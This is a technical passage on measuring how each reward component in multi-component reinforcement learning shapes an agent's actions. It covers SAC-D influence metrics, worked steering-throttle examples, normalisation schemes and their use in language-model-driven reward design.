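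A second difficulty is that the caption describes the dot as near-optimal. At the top of a smooth surface, away from the action limits, the composite gradient is zero. Component 3 is almost flat in this example, so the gradients of components 1 and 2 would have to cancel almost exactly there, giving the two components nearly equal influence. At any point, the lengths of those two gradients can differ by at most the length of the composite gradient plus the length of component 3's gradient. Component 2 can therefore have a much larger influence than component 1 only if the composite Q-function still slopes noticeably at the dot. The illustration shows an arrow for the composite gradient, so the dot isn't exactly at the peak.

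The caption fits the removal effect much better. Removing component 2 would move the best action to the peak of component 1, while removing component 1 would shift it only a little. The caption's explanation of the nearly flat component 3 holds under either measure.

If a reward has just two components, the same cancellation makes their influence exactly equal when the policy has found the best action and that action lies inside the allowed range. This is true even if one component almost entirely determines where the best action lies.

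### A worked example with steering and throttle

Suppose a car's action has two dimensions, steering and throttle, each scaled to run from −1 to 1, with positive steering to the right. Its reward has components for progress, crashes and comfort. In some state, their weighted action gradients $w_i\nabla Q_i$ are $(3,4)$, $(-3,-3)$ and $(0.1,0)$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the influences are

$$I_{\text{progress}}=0.1\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=0.5,$$

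$$I_{\text{crash}}=0.1\sqrt{3^2+3^2}\approx 0.424,$$

$$I_{\text{comfort}}=0.1\times 0.1=0.01.$$

The published formula gives the same results. The composite gradient is $(0.1,1)$, and without the progress component it is $(-2.9,-3)$. The difference is $(3,4)$, which has length 5, and multiplying that length by 0.1 gives 0.5.

These three numbers suggest that progress and crashes matter about equally and that comfort barely matters. They don't reveal that progress and crashes favour nearly opposite actions, because the norm keeps the length of a vector and discards its direction. The cosine of the angle between two gradients recovers this information. It equals their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, and runs from 1 for the same direction through 0 for perpendicular directions to −1 for opposite ones. For progress and crashes it is

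$$\frac{3\cdot(-3)+4\cdot(-3)}{5\times 4.243}\approx -0.99 .$$

The progress and crash-penalty gradients almost cancel. The three influences add up to 0.934, but a small step along the composite gradient moves the action by only about 0.1. The cosine between each component's gradient and the composite gradient is 0.86 for progress, −0.77 for the crash penalty and 0.10 for comfort, so the next small step would roughly follow the progress gradient and go against the crash-penalty gradient.

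A table of the signed steps $\lambda w_i\nabla Q_i$ shows where the conflict lies:

| Component | Steering | Throttle | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | +0.30 | +0.40 | 0.500 |
| Crashes | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0.424 |
| Comfort | +0.01 | 0.00 | 0.010 |
| Sum of the steps | +0.01 | +0.10 | (length 0.100) |

Progress is slightly stronger than the crash penalty on the throttle, but the two cancel exactly on the steering. Comfort alone therefore determines which way the steering would move, although the movement is tiny. A designer who looked only at the influences might decide that comfort could be ignored, so it is worth storing the signed vectors as well as their lengths. For the Hopper, that means three numbers per component in each state.

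### Calculating influence for a trained agent

The calculation needs no new data and no further training:

```
given: state s, policy π, critic with one output Q_i per component,
       component weights w, step size λ

a ← deterministic action of π in state s
treat a as a fixed input, separate from the policy network
for each component i:
    g_i ← slopes of Q_i(s, a) with respect to a
    v_i ← λ · w_i · g_i
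    I_i ← length of v_i
return every v_i and I_i
```

Automatic differentiation, which neural-network libraries already use for training, computes the slopes. With a shared critic, the simplest method is to run one backward pass per component. As a check, differentiating the weighted sum of the outputs in a separate pass and multiplying the result by $\lambda$ should give the sum of the vectors $v_i$, apart from rounding.

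The weights are easy to get wrong. If the environment returns the Hopper's control cost as $-0.001\|a\|^2$, the critic's output already includes the weight, and $w_i$ should be 1. If it returns $-\|a\|^2$, $w_i$ should be 0.001. Applying the weight twice makes the influence a thousand times too small, and leaving it out makes it a thousand times too large. The configuration in Sony's published SAC-D code (Sony, 2022) has a setting for the number of reward components but none for their weights, so it is safest to include the weights in the component rewards and leave $w_i$ at 1.

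The gradient's length also depends on the units of the action. MacGlashan and colleagues use policies whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, then rescale them if the environment uses a different range. Suppose that 1 unit of steering in the example stands for 30 degrees. Measured per degree, the steering slope of progress falls from 3 to 0.1 while its throttle slope stays at 4, so steering contributes almost nothing to the length. Scaling every dimension to the same range avoids this problem, but it still treats a full turn of the wheel as equal to full throttle, and the designer has to decide whether that makes sense.

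### Choosing the action

MacGlashan and colleagues specify a deterministic action for $\bar a$, "such as the mode" (the action with the highest probability density). For each action dimension, their policy draws a number from a normal distribution and applies tanh, which maps it to the range from −1 to 1. In evaluation episodes, they replace the random draw with the distribution's mean $\mu$, so the action is $\tanh(\mu)$.

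Because tanh preserves order, $\tanh(\mu)$ is the median of each action dimension, but it isn't always the mode. When the spread is wide, tanh concentrates probability near the action limits. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation above about 0.71, the distribution has two peaks, and neither is at 0. The difference between $\tanh(\mu)$ and the mode is usually negligible for a well-trained policy with a small spread, but it may not be early in training. An advantage of using $\tanh(\mu)$ is that the agent takes this action during evaluation.

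Alternatively, one can draw many actions from the policy and average the results. This is closer to training, because SAC-D's policy update uses sampled actions. Averaging also smooths out irregularities in the critic. MacGlashan and colleagues' networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The output of such a network is made up of many flat pieces joined at edges, so its slope can jump between two almost identical actions.

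The result depends on whether you take the lengths of the gradients before or after averaging. Suppose the crash penalty has a steering slope of 3 in half of the sampled actions and −3 in the other half, as might happen when the car is centred between two walls. Averaging the lengths gives 3, which shows that the penalty responds strongly to steering. Averaging the vectors first gives 0, because the opposite slopes cancel. Both results are correct, but they measure different things, so a report should state which average it uses.

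### Choosing the critic

SAC-D trains two critics, and their slopes generally differ. The published formula has one set of critic parameters, but MacGlashan and colleagues don't specify which critic they belong to. Their policy update uses whichever critic has the lower composite value for the sampled action. Using that critic to compute influence would measure the slopes that the policy update uses at that action. But the lower critic can change from one state to the next, which may cause a jump in influence that has nothing to do with the car or robot.

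Sony's code always uses the first critic. This avoids such jumps but ignores the second critic, even in states where the second has the lower value and would guide the policy update. Computing influence with both critics takes little extra computation and gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. If the crash penalty's influence is 0.42 under one critic and 0.15 under the other, neither number supports a strong conclusion. Taking the smaller influence separately for each component would mix the two networks, as the naive version of SAC-D did with its targets.

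Sony's function also lets the user choose the action. It takes a state and an action and returns the relative influence of each component, so it works for the deterministic action, sampled actions, or an action the agent never took.

### Including or excluding the entropy component

The entropy bonus is output $m+1$ of SAC-D's critic. MacGlashan and colleagues define fractional influence with a sum that runs only to $m$, so their formula leaves entropy out. They don't discuss this choice. It makes sense for comparing the designer's own components, but if the entropy output changes steeply with the action, those components don't fully explain the action. For example, a robot might favour a stable posture partly because it can then tolerate more random movements later.

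Leaving entropy out can introduce an error when using the published formula. If a program computes the composite gradient from SAC-D's full sum, which includes entropy, and subtracts the gradient of a sum over only the designer's other components, the entropy gradient remains in every difference. Component $i$'s influence then becomes $\lambda\|w_i\nabla Q_i+w_{m+1}\nabla Q_{m+1}\|_2$, so a component with zero gradient would appear to have influence. Computing $\lambda|w_i|\|\nabla Q_i\|_2$ directly avoids this error.

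The entropy output covers only part of the incentive to act randomly, even when it has its own row in the table. It predicts the entropy bonuses from the next state onward, while the bonus for the current state enters the policy update as a separate term outside the critic. The gradients of all $m+1$ outputs therefore need not sum to zero, even when training has finished.

The documentation of Sony's function doesn't specify whether the relative influences include entropy, although the default critic has an output for it. A user can check by running the function on a Hopper agent. Four returned values would mean that entropy is included as a component. Three values that add up to less than 1 would suggest that the function counts entropy in the total but doesn't list it.

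## Putting components on a common scale

An influence of 0.42 means little on its own, because it depends on the step size and on the scale of the rewards. To compare components, MacGlashan and colleagues divide each influence by the sum of all the influences in the same state. They call the result fractional influence:

$$\hat I_i(s)=\frac{I_i(s)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} I_j(s)}=\frac{|w_i|\,\|\nabla_{\bar a}Q_i^{\pi}(s,\bar a)\|_2}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}|w_j|\,\|\nabla_{\bar a}Q_j^{\pi}(s,\bar a)\|_2}.$$

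These shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Any factor that multiplies the whole reward cancels, as the step size does, so a designer can compare agents trained on differently scaled versions of the same reward. In the car example, the influences of 0.5, 0.424 and 0.01 become 54% for progress, 45% for the crash penalty and 1% for comfort.

Converting influences to shares discards their overall size. If all three gradients were a thousand times shorter, the shares would stay the same, even though small changes of action would make no noticeable difference to the car. A Hopper in a state where every torque is about equally good could have the same shares as one that is about to fall, so it makes sense to plot the sum of the influences next to the shares. Where that sum is close to zero, the shares mostly reflect noise in the critic, and a program can leave them blank.

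### Keeping the weight inside the measure

A component's weight alone is a poor guide to its influence. *PUMA* (Wang, Yao et al., 2026) trains a four-legged robot to do parkour with a reward that has a weight of −10 on collisions and −0.00000025 on squared joint accelerations. Collisions don't matter 40 million times as much as smooth joint motion. The robot has at most a few collisions at a time, while squared accelerations can be enormous, so their weight has to be tiny.

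The same problem arises in language models, which combine vectors by multiplying each one by an attention weight and adding the results. According to *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), a vector with a large weight contributes almost nothing if the vector is close to zero. Similarly, a reward component's influence depends on the product of its weight and the slope of $Q_i$, so either one alone is misleading.

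The product also doesn't depend on the units of the reward. Suppose a designer multiplies a component's reward by $c$ and divides its weight by $c$, for instance to report energy in joules instead of kilojoules. The total reward is unchanged, so the policy and its future behaviour can stay the same. The component's Q-function becomes $c$ times as large, and

$$\frac{w_i}{c}\,\nabla_{\bar a}\big(c\,Q_i^{\pi}\big)=w_i\,\nabla_{\bar a}Q_i^{\pi}.$$

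This holds exactly for the true Q-functions but only roughly for learned ones. SAC-D without CAGrad trains its critic on the unweighted average of the component losses. Each loss is a squared error, so multiplying a reward by $c$ multiplies its loss by $c^2$ for the same relative error. If the Hopper's environment returns $-\|a\|^2$ instead of $-0.001\|a\|^2$, the control cost's loss becomes a million times larger. Putting the weight into the reward prevents bookkeeping mistakes, but it can make the control cost's loss so small that the critic's shared layers learn little about it. Training the critic with and without the weight in the reward and comparing the shares would show how much this matters for a given agent.

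### The units of the action

Rescaling the action changes the shares, even with a perfect critic. Suppose a car has a lane-keeping reward that depends only on steering, with a weighted gradient of (3, 0), and a speed reward that depends only on throttle, with a weighted gradient of (0, 4). The shares are 3/7 = 43% for lane keeping and 4/7 = 57% for speed.

Rescaling the throttle to run from −10 to 10 instead of −1 to 1 gives each unit a tenth of its former effect, so the speed gradient becomes (0, 0.4). The shares become 3/3.4 = 88% for lane keeping and 12% for speed, although the car drives exactly as before.

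To remove this dependence, the designer has to choose a reference amount $s_k$ for each action dimension $k$ and multiply the slope in that dimension by it:

$$I_i^{S}(s)=\lambda\,\big\|w_i\,S\,\nabla_{\bar a}Q_i^{\pi}(s,\bar a)\big\|_2,\qquad S=\mathrm{diag}(s_1,\dots,s_n).$$

If the throttle's numbers become ten times larger, its reference amount does too, and the product stays at 4.

The simplest reference amount is half the allowed range of each dimension, which has the same effect as rescaling every action to run from −1 to 1. It is fixed in advance and the same for every agent that controls the same machine. Its weakness is that a policy may use only a small part of the range. If a robot could turn one joint by 90 degrees but never turns it by more than five, the reference amount is still based on the full range.

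Alternatively, $s_k$ can be the policy's standard deviation in that dimension. Suppose the policy draws $a=\bar a+S\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is independent random noise with variance 1 in each dimension. For small noise, the component's weighted value changes by about $w_i\nabla Q_i\cdot S\epsilon$, and the standard deviation of that change is $\|w_iS\nabla Q_i\|_2$. Without the factor $\lambda$, the scaled influence is therefore roughly how much the component's weighted value varies among the actions the policy draws. With standard deviations of 0.1 in steering and 0.3 in throttle, the two gradients have scaled lengths of 0.3 and 1.2, and the shares are 20% and 80%.

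*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) notes that many continuous-control policies are normal distributions with a fixed variance. If that variance is the same in every dimension, it cancels in the shares and corrects nothing. A learned spread depends on the training method. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) found that their algorithm, GCR-PPO, tended to reduce the policy's spread compared with ordinary PPO, and they retuned the entropy bonus for both methods to correct for this. Such a reduction would change the shares unless it were equal in all dimensions.

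A more basic problem is that multiplying by the spread can understate a component's influence. A policy that has to steer precisely between two walls learns a small spread in steering, which shrinks the measured influence of the crash penalty, even though that penalty is why the steering has to be precise. The range is therefore safer for comparing agents, while the spread suits questions about one agent's random variation.

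### The way the reward is divided

The shares also change when the designer splits the same total reward into different components, even though the policy stays the same. Suppose progress has a weighted gradient of (1, 0) and comfort has (0, 1), so each has a share of 50%. The code might compute progress as a speed reward minus a speeding penalty, with gradients of (10, 0) and (−9, 0). If the designer treats these two terms as separate components, speed gets 50%, speeding gets 45% and comfort drops to 5%.

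Some shaping rewards show this in an extreme form. They pay $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ at each step, where $\Phi$ is a score for the state, such as minus the distance to a goal. If the episode never ends and the scores stay bounded, all the later scores cancel in the discounted sum:

$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

The score of the current state doesn't depend on the action, so this component has no influence. But if the environment returns $\gamma\Phi(s')$ and $-\Phi(s)$ as two components, their Q-functions have equal and opposite slopes, which may be steep. Each would appear to shape the action, although together they can't change it.

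Merging components can hide a conflict between them and raise the shares of the others. In the car example, adding the progress gradient (3, 4) to the crash gradient (−3, −3) gives (0, 1). The merged component has a share of 91%, comfort's share rises from 1% to 9%, and the results no longer show that progress and crash conflict over steering.

Shares from two agents are comparable only if both rewards have the same components. Within one agent, a designer who has stored the signed vectors can try different groupings without retraining, by adding the vectors in each group and then computing the length of each sum. Components that were grouped before training can't be separated this way. Wang and colleagues, for example, sort 13 reward terms into three groups and train one critic per group, so those critics provide no separate estimate for collisions.

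A possible warning sign comes from *AtP* (2024), which presents a method for finding the parts of a language model that produce a given behaviour. Its cancellation ratio compares the size of a sum of effects with the sum of their sizes. For action gradients, with $v_i=w_i\nabla_{\bar a}Q_i^\pi$, the corresponding ratio is

$$1-\frac{\big\|\sum_i v_i\big\|_2}{\sum_i\|v_i\|_2}.$$

Splitting progress in the example above raises the ratio from 0.29 to 0.93, but a high ratio doesn't prove that the reward is badly divided. Whenever a policy has found the best action inside the allowed range, the composite gradient is close to zero and the ratio is close to 1, whatever the components are. A more specific sign of bad division is that two components have nearly opposite gradients of nearly equal length in almost every state, in which case they probably belong in a single component.

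### Signed shares

The sensitivity to splitting comes from the norm, since the lengths of two vectors don't add up to the length of their sum. Projections do add up. Let $v=\sum_j v_j$ be the composite gradient. The signed share of component $i$ is

$$p_i=\frac{v_i\cdot v}{v\cdot v}.$$

A component's signed share is positive when the component pulls in the direction of the composite gradient and negative when it pulls against it. The shares add up to 1 because their numerators add up to the denominator, $v\cdot v$. If the designer splits a component in two, the parts' shares add up to the original share and the other shares don't change. *Contribution Weights* (2026) uses a similar projection to measure how much each vector contributes to the weighted sums inside a language model. In both cases, the result depends on the vector's weight, its length and its alignment with the others.

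For the car, the composite gradient is (0.1, 1), and the signed shares are 426% for progress, −327% for the crash penalty and 1% for comfort. The signs are right, but the shares are very large because the composite gradient is short and its squared length is the denominator. The table shows what happens when only the crash penalty's slope in the throttle dimension changes.

| | Slope −3.0 | Slope −3.9 | Slope −4.1 |
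|---|---|---|---|
| Progress, fractional influence | 54% | 50% | 49% |
| Crashes, fractional influence | 45% | 49% | 50% |
| Comfort, fractional influence | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Progress, signed share | 426% | 3500% | −500% |
| Crashes, signed share | −327% | −3450% | 550% |
| Comfort, signed share | 1% | 50% | 50% |

Changing one slope from −3.9 to −4.1, or about 5%, moves the signed share of progress from 3500% to −500%, while fractional influence hardly changes. A critic's slopes can easily be wrong by 5%, and successful training produces composite gradients close to zero, so signed shares are least reliable for the agents designers most want to explain. They work better early in training, or when the best action lies at a limit, such as full throttle, because the composite gradient is still large.

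*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), which traces a neural network's output back to its parts, treats the same instability by putting a floor under the denominator. If $r_i$ is the signed contribution of part $i$, the denominator becomes

$$\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)\cdot\max\Big(\Big|\sum_i r_i\Big|,\ \beta\sum_i|r_i|\Big),$$

with $\beta=0.8$. No share can then exceed $1/\beta$, or 125%. Applied to the car with $r_i=v_i\cdot v$, the floor reduces the original shares to 71%, −54% and 0.2%, which no longer add up to 1. It doesn't stop the signs from flipping. When the slope goes from −3.9 to −4.1, the share of progress still goes from 62% to −57%, because the direction of the composite gradient has changed. It is simpler to report fractional influence together with the signed vectors, and to use signed shares only where the composite gradient is clearly longer than its likely error.

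### Two ways to normalise advantages

Algorithms like PPO usually have no action gradients to compare, so they use advantages instead. An advantage is an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the policy's average in that state, and the algorithm can compute one for each reward component. Before updating the policy, the algorithm usually rescales the advantages in each batch of experience. Robotics researchers do this in two ways that treat the size of a component very differently.

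Elanjimattathil Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking*, standardise each advantage separately. Their robot has four legs and an arm, and its reward terms fall into three groups, for locomotion, manipulation and the timing of foot contacts. Each group has its own critic. The total advantage at step $t$ is

$$\hat A_t=\sum_i\frac{A_t^{(i)}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

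where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of group $i$'s advantage. Multiplying a group's rewards by 10 multiplies its advantages, mean and standard deviation by 10, so nothing changes. When they scaled the locomotion or manipulation rewards by 5 or 10, the robot still learned both tasks. With a single critic for the total reward, it learned only the task with the larger rewards.

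That robustness comes from removing differences in scale between the groups, so a designer can't make locomotion count twice as much by doubling its rewards. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025) restores some control by multiplying each standardised advantage by a weight before adding them up. Each weight sets how strongly a group's typical variation counts, rather than the value of one unit of its reward.

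In GCR-PPO, Munn and colleagues instead keep the relative scale. They centre each component's advantage but divide all of them by one number:

$$\hat{\mathbf A}_t=\frac{\mathbf A_t-\boldsymbol\mu}{\sqrt{\mathbf 1^{\top}C\,\mathbf 1+\varepsilon}}.$$

Here $\mathbf A_t$ is the list of component advantages at step $t$, $\boldsymbol\mu$ is the list of their batch means, and $C$ is their covariance matrix. The sum of all the entries of $C$, $\mathbf 1^\top C\,\mathbf 1$, is the variance of the summed advantage, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. After normalization, the sum has a variance of 1, but a component that varied ten times as much as another before still does.

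Suppose a batch has four steps and two components, progress and energy, with these advantages:

| Progress | Energy | Sum after separate standardising | Sum on a common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.95 |
| 10 | −1 | 0 | 0.78 |
| −10 | 1 | 0 | −0.78 |
| −10 | −1 | −1.73 | −0.95 |

The standard deviations are 11.55 for progress and 1.155 for energy, so separate standardising turns every entry into 0.87 or −0.87. The covariance between the components is zero, so the common divisor is $\sqrt{133.3+1.33}=11.6$. In the second row, the action gained 10 units of progress and lost 1 unit on energy. With the common divisor, the algorithm makes that action more likely. After separate standardising, it does not, because the gain and the loss cancel.

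Wang and colleagues add up their weighted advantages and then normalise the sum, which gives the same total as normalising them on a common scale. Their results suggest that separate critics can help even when the relative scale is preserved. When climbing a platform with the help of a wall inclined at 80 degrees, the robot succeeded in 94.7% of trials with three critics and 19.9% with one.

Standardising each component separately is most justified when nobody chose their relative scale deliberately. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes a language model trained with one reward between 0 and 1 and another whose size depends on the model's vocabulary. When training combined the two before normalising, the vocabulary-dependent reward dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten.

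In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give another argument, also from language models. The method they compare theirs against normalises the total reward within each small group of answers to one prompt. In a group of two, if one answer scores 0 and the other scores 1 or 2, the normalised values are −0.71 and 0.71 either way, so meeting two goals counts no more than meeting one. This argument is weaker for robots trained like those of Munn and colleagues, because a whole batch shares one divisor, so a summed advantage of 2 stays twice as large as one of 1.

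Putting components on a common scale can exaggerate their size when they conflict. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows that negative covariances shrink the divisor and so enlarge every advantage. If progress is 10 whenever energy is −9, and −10 whenever energy is 9, the sum is always 1 or −1. Dividing by its standard deviation leaves components of 8.7 and −7.8. Near-cancellation inflates signed shares too, but here the ratio between the components stays correct.

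The common scale is the right choice for measuring how much each component shaped the action, because the agent learned from the reward with its weights included. Standardising each component separately shows whether it favours an action unusually strongly for that component, which can pick out the few steps where a rarely active crash penalty matters. If the agent was trained on separately standardised advantages, the reward weights no longer describe the trade-offs it learned. Each group's effective weight was $1/\sigma_i$, which changed from batch to batch, so anyone measuring influence for such an agent has to record those standard deviations during training.

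## Reading influence over an episode and over training

A set of influences describes a single state, but a robot passes through hundreds of states in an episode and millions during training. MacGlashan and colleagues use two displays to summarize influences across states. One plots each component's fractional influence, its share of the total, at every time step of an episode. The other averages these shares at each stage of training and shows them as stacked bands that add up to 1, with the component that has the largest share at the end of training at the bottom.

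### One episode on the obstacle course

MacGlashan and colleagues plot one evaluation episode of an agent trained on Bipedal Walker Hardcore, the obstacle version of the walking task. The reward has four components: forward progress, a penalty for falling, a penalty for using the motors, and a shaping reward for keeping the head steady. Forward progress has a larger share of the influence than the falling penalty for almost the whole episode. The order reverses twice, first when the robot is about to fall into a pit and again when it gets stuck at an obstacle. After the first reversal, forward progress regains its lead once the robot is stable. They conclude that an agent that can't move forward prefers standing to falling, and that it may need more exploration if there is a way past the obstacle.

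The two reversals may have different causes, because a component's share rises either when its own influence grows or when the others' influence shrinks. For example, if we ignore the two minor components, forward progress might have an influence of 4 on open ground and the falling penalty an influence of 1, which gives shares of 80% and 20%. At the pit, a small change in torque can decide whether the robot falls, so the penalty's influence might jump to 16 while that of forward progress stays at 4. At the obstacle, no torque moves the robot forward, so the influence of forward progress might drop to 0.25 while the penalty's stays at 1. The shares are 20% and 80% in both places, but the risk of falling has become more sensitive to the action only at the pit. Plotting the raw influences below the shares would distinguish the two cases.

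Influence also has no direction, so the plot alone can't show that the agent prefers standing. Drawing that conclusion requires watching the robot or checking the direction of the penalty's signed vector.

### Averaging the shares or adding up the influences

To summarise many states, the designer has to choose between averaging the shares and adding up the raw influences before computing shares. The results can be very different:

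| | Progress, influence | Falling, influence | Progress, share | Falling, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 10% |
| State 2 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 90% |
| Average of the shares | | | 50% | 50% |
| Sum of the influences | 19 | 91 | 17% | 83% |

Let $T(s)=\sum_j I_j(s)$ be the total influence in state $s$. The share computed from the sums is

$$\frac{\sum_s I_i(s)}{\sum_s T(s)}=\sum_s\frac{T(s)}{\sum_{s'}T(s')}\,\hat I_i(s),$$

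which is also an average of the shares, except that each state counts in proportion to its total influence. State 2 has a total of 100 and state 1 a total of 10, so state 2 counts ten times as much.

Averaging the shares shows how much of the influence a component has in a typical state. Adding up the influences before computing shares shows how much of the whole episode's influence came from that component, which gives more weight to moments when small changes in the action matter a lot. A designer can average the shares to learn what drives a robot's ordinary walking, but the sums are more useful for studying its most sensitive moments.

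When a spacecraft has landed and is waiting for its reward, the total influence may be almost zero, so the shares are mostly noise. Averaging the shares still gives each waiting step as much weight as a step of the descent. If the influences are summed instead, a few states where the critic has learned a wrongly steep slope can dominate the result. Sums also give more weight to agents with steeper critics, which makes them awkward for comparing several agents or stages of training. MacGlashan and colleagues average the shares, which avoids this problem.

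The measured influence also depends on which states are averaged. Suppose a Hopper falls after 50 steps in nine episodes and runs for 1000 steps in the tenth. The tenth episode then supplies 69% of the states. Averaging within each episode first, then across episodes, gives all ten equal weight.

### Ten agents learning to land

MacGlashan and colleagues use ten trials of Lunar Lander to make a stacked plot of the average shares of all nine components over training. They draw four conclusions from it.

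The reward for landing contributes almost nothing at first, which makes sense because an untrained agent rarely lands and its critic has few examples to learn from. The crash penalty starts with a large share that later shrinks, which MacGlashan and colleagues interpret as the agent first learning to avoid crashes. The share would also shrink if the penalty's influence stayed constant while the other components' influence grew, so the raw influences are worth checking here too.

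The shaping rewards for position, angle and velocity keep large shares of the influence throughout. MacGlashan and colleagues see this as a sign that the agent may rely too heavily on them, although it isn't obvious that shaping rewards should show any influence.

Finally, several components never gain much influence, and MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that they may be unnecessary or may need more attention. These possibilities call for opposite changes to the reward, and a component's average share isn't enough to tell which one applies. For example, a penalty with a share of 90% in 2% of the states and none elsewhere averages only 1.8%, but it could prevent a crash in those states. Plotting a high percentile of each component's share next to the average would reveal such a component. Retraining without it would then test whether the agent needs it.

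Averaging over trials can hide differences between agents in the same way. If a component has a share of 60% in five agents and 0% in the other five, the plot shows 30%, a share that no agent has. Ten agents are few enough to plot each as a separate line.

### From a diagnosis to a change in the reward

MacGlashan and colleagues also used influence to decide what to change in a reward. On the obstacle course, the falling penalty had more influence than forward progress early in training, and the order reversed as the agents improved. This alone doesn't prove that anything was wrong, since learning to avoid falls first is sensible. But the forward component's returns and predicted values were both close to zero, so in many episodes the robot didn't move and wasn't predicted to. Since random policies mostly fall, MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that the penalty was inhibiting exploration.

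Their remedy, the gradually rising penalty weight mentioned earlier, followed this schedule:

$$w_{\text{failure}}(t)=\tanh\big(\beta\,|t-\tau|_+\big),\qquad \beta=0.0004,\quad \tau=100.$$

Here $t$ is the number of gradient steps, and $|x|_+$ equals $x$ when $x$ is at least zero and 0.01 otherwise. The formula doesn't match the accompanying text, in which the weight starts at 0.01 and comes close to 1 after a million gradient steps. The formula gives 0.000004 before step 100 and already reaches $\tanh(3.96)\approx0.999$ at $t=10{,}000$. Counting $t$ in hundreds of steps would fix the timing but not the starting value, and this is only a guess at the cause of the mismatch, so the schedule is worth plotting before reuse.

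The difference changes how to interpret the experiment, because MacGlashan and colleagues compared forward progress over the first 200,000 gradient steps. With the printed constants, the penalty had almost its full weight for 95% of that period, so a brief reduction at the start would have been enough to change what the agents learned. If the weight took a million steps to approach 1, it had reached only about two thirds by the end of the comparison, and the agents had trained with a reduced penalty throughout.

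The gain in forward progress is based on the average forward return over all evaluation episodes in that period. Each of the ten agents ran ten episodes every 1000 steps, or about 2000 episodes per agent. Since the experiment changed only the penalty's weight, the gain is good evidence that the full penalty held back forward progress early in training.

The evidence that it did so by inhibiting exploration is weaker. When the penalty for falling is smaller, an agent can also gain forward reward by lunging ahead and falling, and the forward return doesn't subtract that penalty. Counting the falls and recording the total return under the original weights would help distinguish between the two explanations.

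MacGlashan and colleagues also show that forward progress dominates from early on when the penalty follows the schedule. This result adds little, because the weight is a factor in the influence formula. If the penalty has 80% of the influence and forward progress 20%, cutting the penalty's weight to 0.01 reduces its share to about 4%, even if no slope changes. Reducing the early weight of a component with a small share, such as the head reward, would be a more informative control. If that helped just as much, the influence plot would not have identified the right component. The experiment is convincing as an illustration of how to work with these tools, which is how MacGlashan and colleagues present it.

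A similar problem appeared in *PhySA* (2026), which trains simulated humanoids with a reward that includes scores from a vision-language model (one that interprets both images and text). In a pilot run, this model gave near-zero scores while the humanoid was still falling over, so the policy learned to sit. To address this, *PhySA* cut the weight of the scores to a fifth early in training. This is one pilot run without a controlled comparison, but it suggests that weight schedules are useful beyond the walking task.

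### Component statistics in automated reward design

Language models now do some of this diagnostic work. In iterative reward design, a language model writes a reward function, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the function using a report on the results. The reward is usually a weighted sum of components, so the model, like a human designer, has to choose which one to change.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, sorts the feedback used by 12 published systems that train policies into four categories: overall scores, statistics on each component's rewards, recorded trajectories, and written critiques. Eight of the 12 systems use component statistics. No category covers component Q-values or action gradients.

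The pattern goes back to Eureka, a 2024 system. According to *RDA* (2026), Eureka's reports give the mean, minimum and maximum of each component. *RF-Agent* (2026) gives the language model the same three statistics and values recorded at regular intervals, and prompts it to combine the components that performed well. In *MLREF* (2026), the model compares two rounds of training, looks at the reward trend for each module, and attributes changes in performance to differences between the rounds.

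*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for a racing game. A language model writes the reward components and weights, then receives the reward function's value at different points in training and a description of how the agent drove. Four of the six authors had worked on the influence metric, and they train the agent with a variant of soft actor-critic, so they could have given the critic one output per component and reported influences. Their feedback uses rewards instead.

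Other systems don't rely on component statistics. *RDA* uses a vision-language model to look for failures in the agent's behaviour. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) passes on the success rate, the reward and a diagnosis of the failure type. *PhySA* finds the weakest aspect of the humanoid's movement in recent training metrics and changes a reward term according to a fixed rule. For example, if the knees are the problem, it increases the penalty for using the knee motors. A person wrote that rule in advance, so *PhySA* doesn't measure whether the reward term affects how the knees move.

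Human designers can get feedback on a reward function before any training. The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how well the function matches people's preferences between pairs of recorded trajectories. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, so a reward that matches nine preferences out of ten scores 0.8. Ma and colleagues use it to discard unpromising rewards, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) tests whether it helps practitioners choose weights for Lunar Lander. The coefficient measures agreement with people's preferences, but it can't show which component shapes the trained agent.

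Reward statistics can miss the influence of a component that works by deterrence. Once a walking robot has learned never to fall, the mean, minimum and maximum of its falling penalty are all zero. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses prompts that tell the language model that training can't optimise a component whose values barely change, and that suggest rescaling, rewriting or discarding it. A model that followed this advice might delete the penalty that keeps the robot from falling. The same prompts say to rescale any component that is much larger than the others, such as the Hopper's survival bonus, even though a large component may have little influence.

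Averages also don't show how much a component varies. In language models that interpret images, *Dr. Seg* (2026) shows that a component's effect on the update depends on its standard deviation multiplied by its correlation with the score function, which is the gradient of an output's log-probability with respect to the policy's parameters. Suppose one component alternates between 0.49 and 0.51 and another between 0 and 1. Both average 0.5, but the second varies 50 times as much and dominates the update if the correlations are similar. Minimum and maximum values over training don't isolate the variation between actions at one stage, because they also include gradual improvement.

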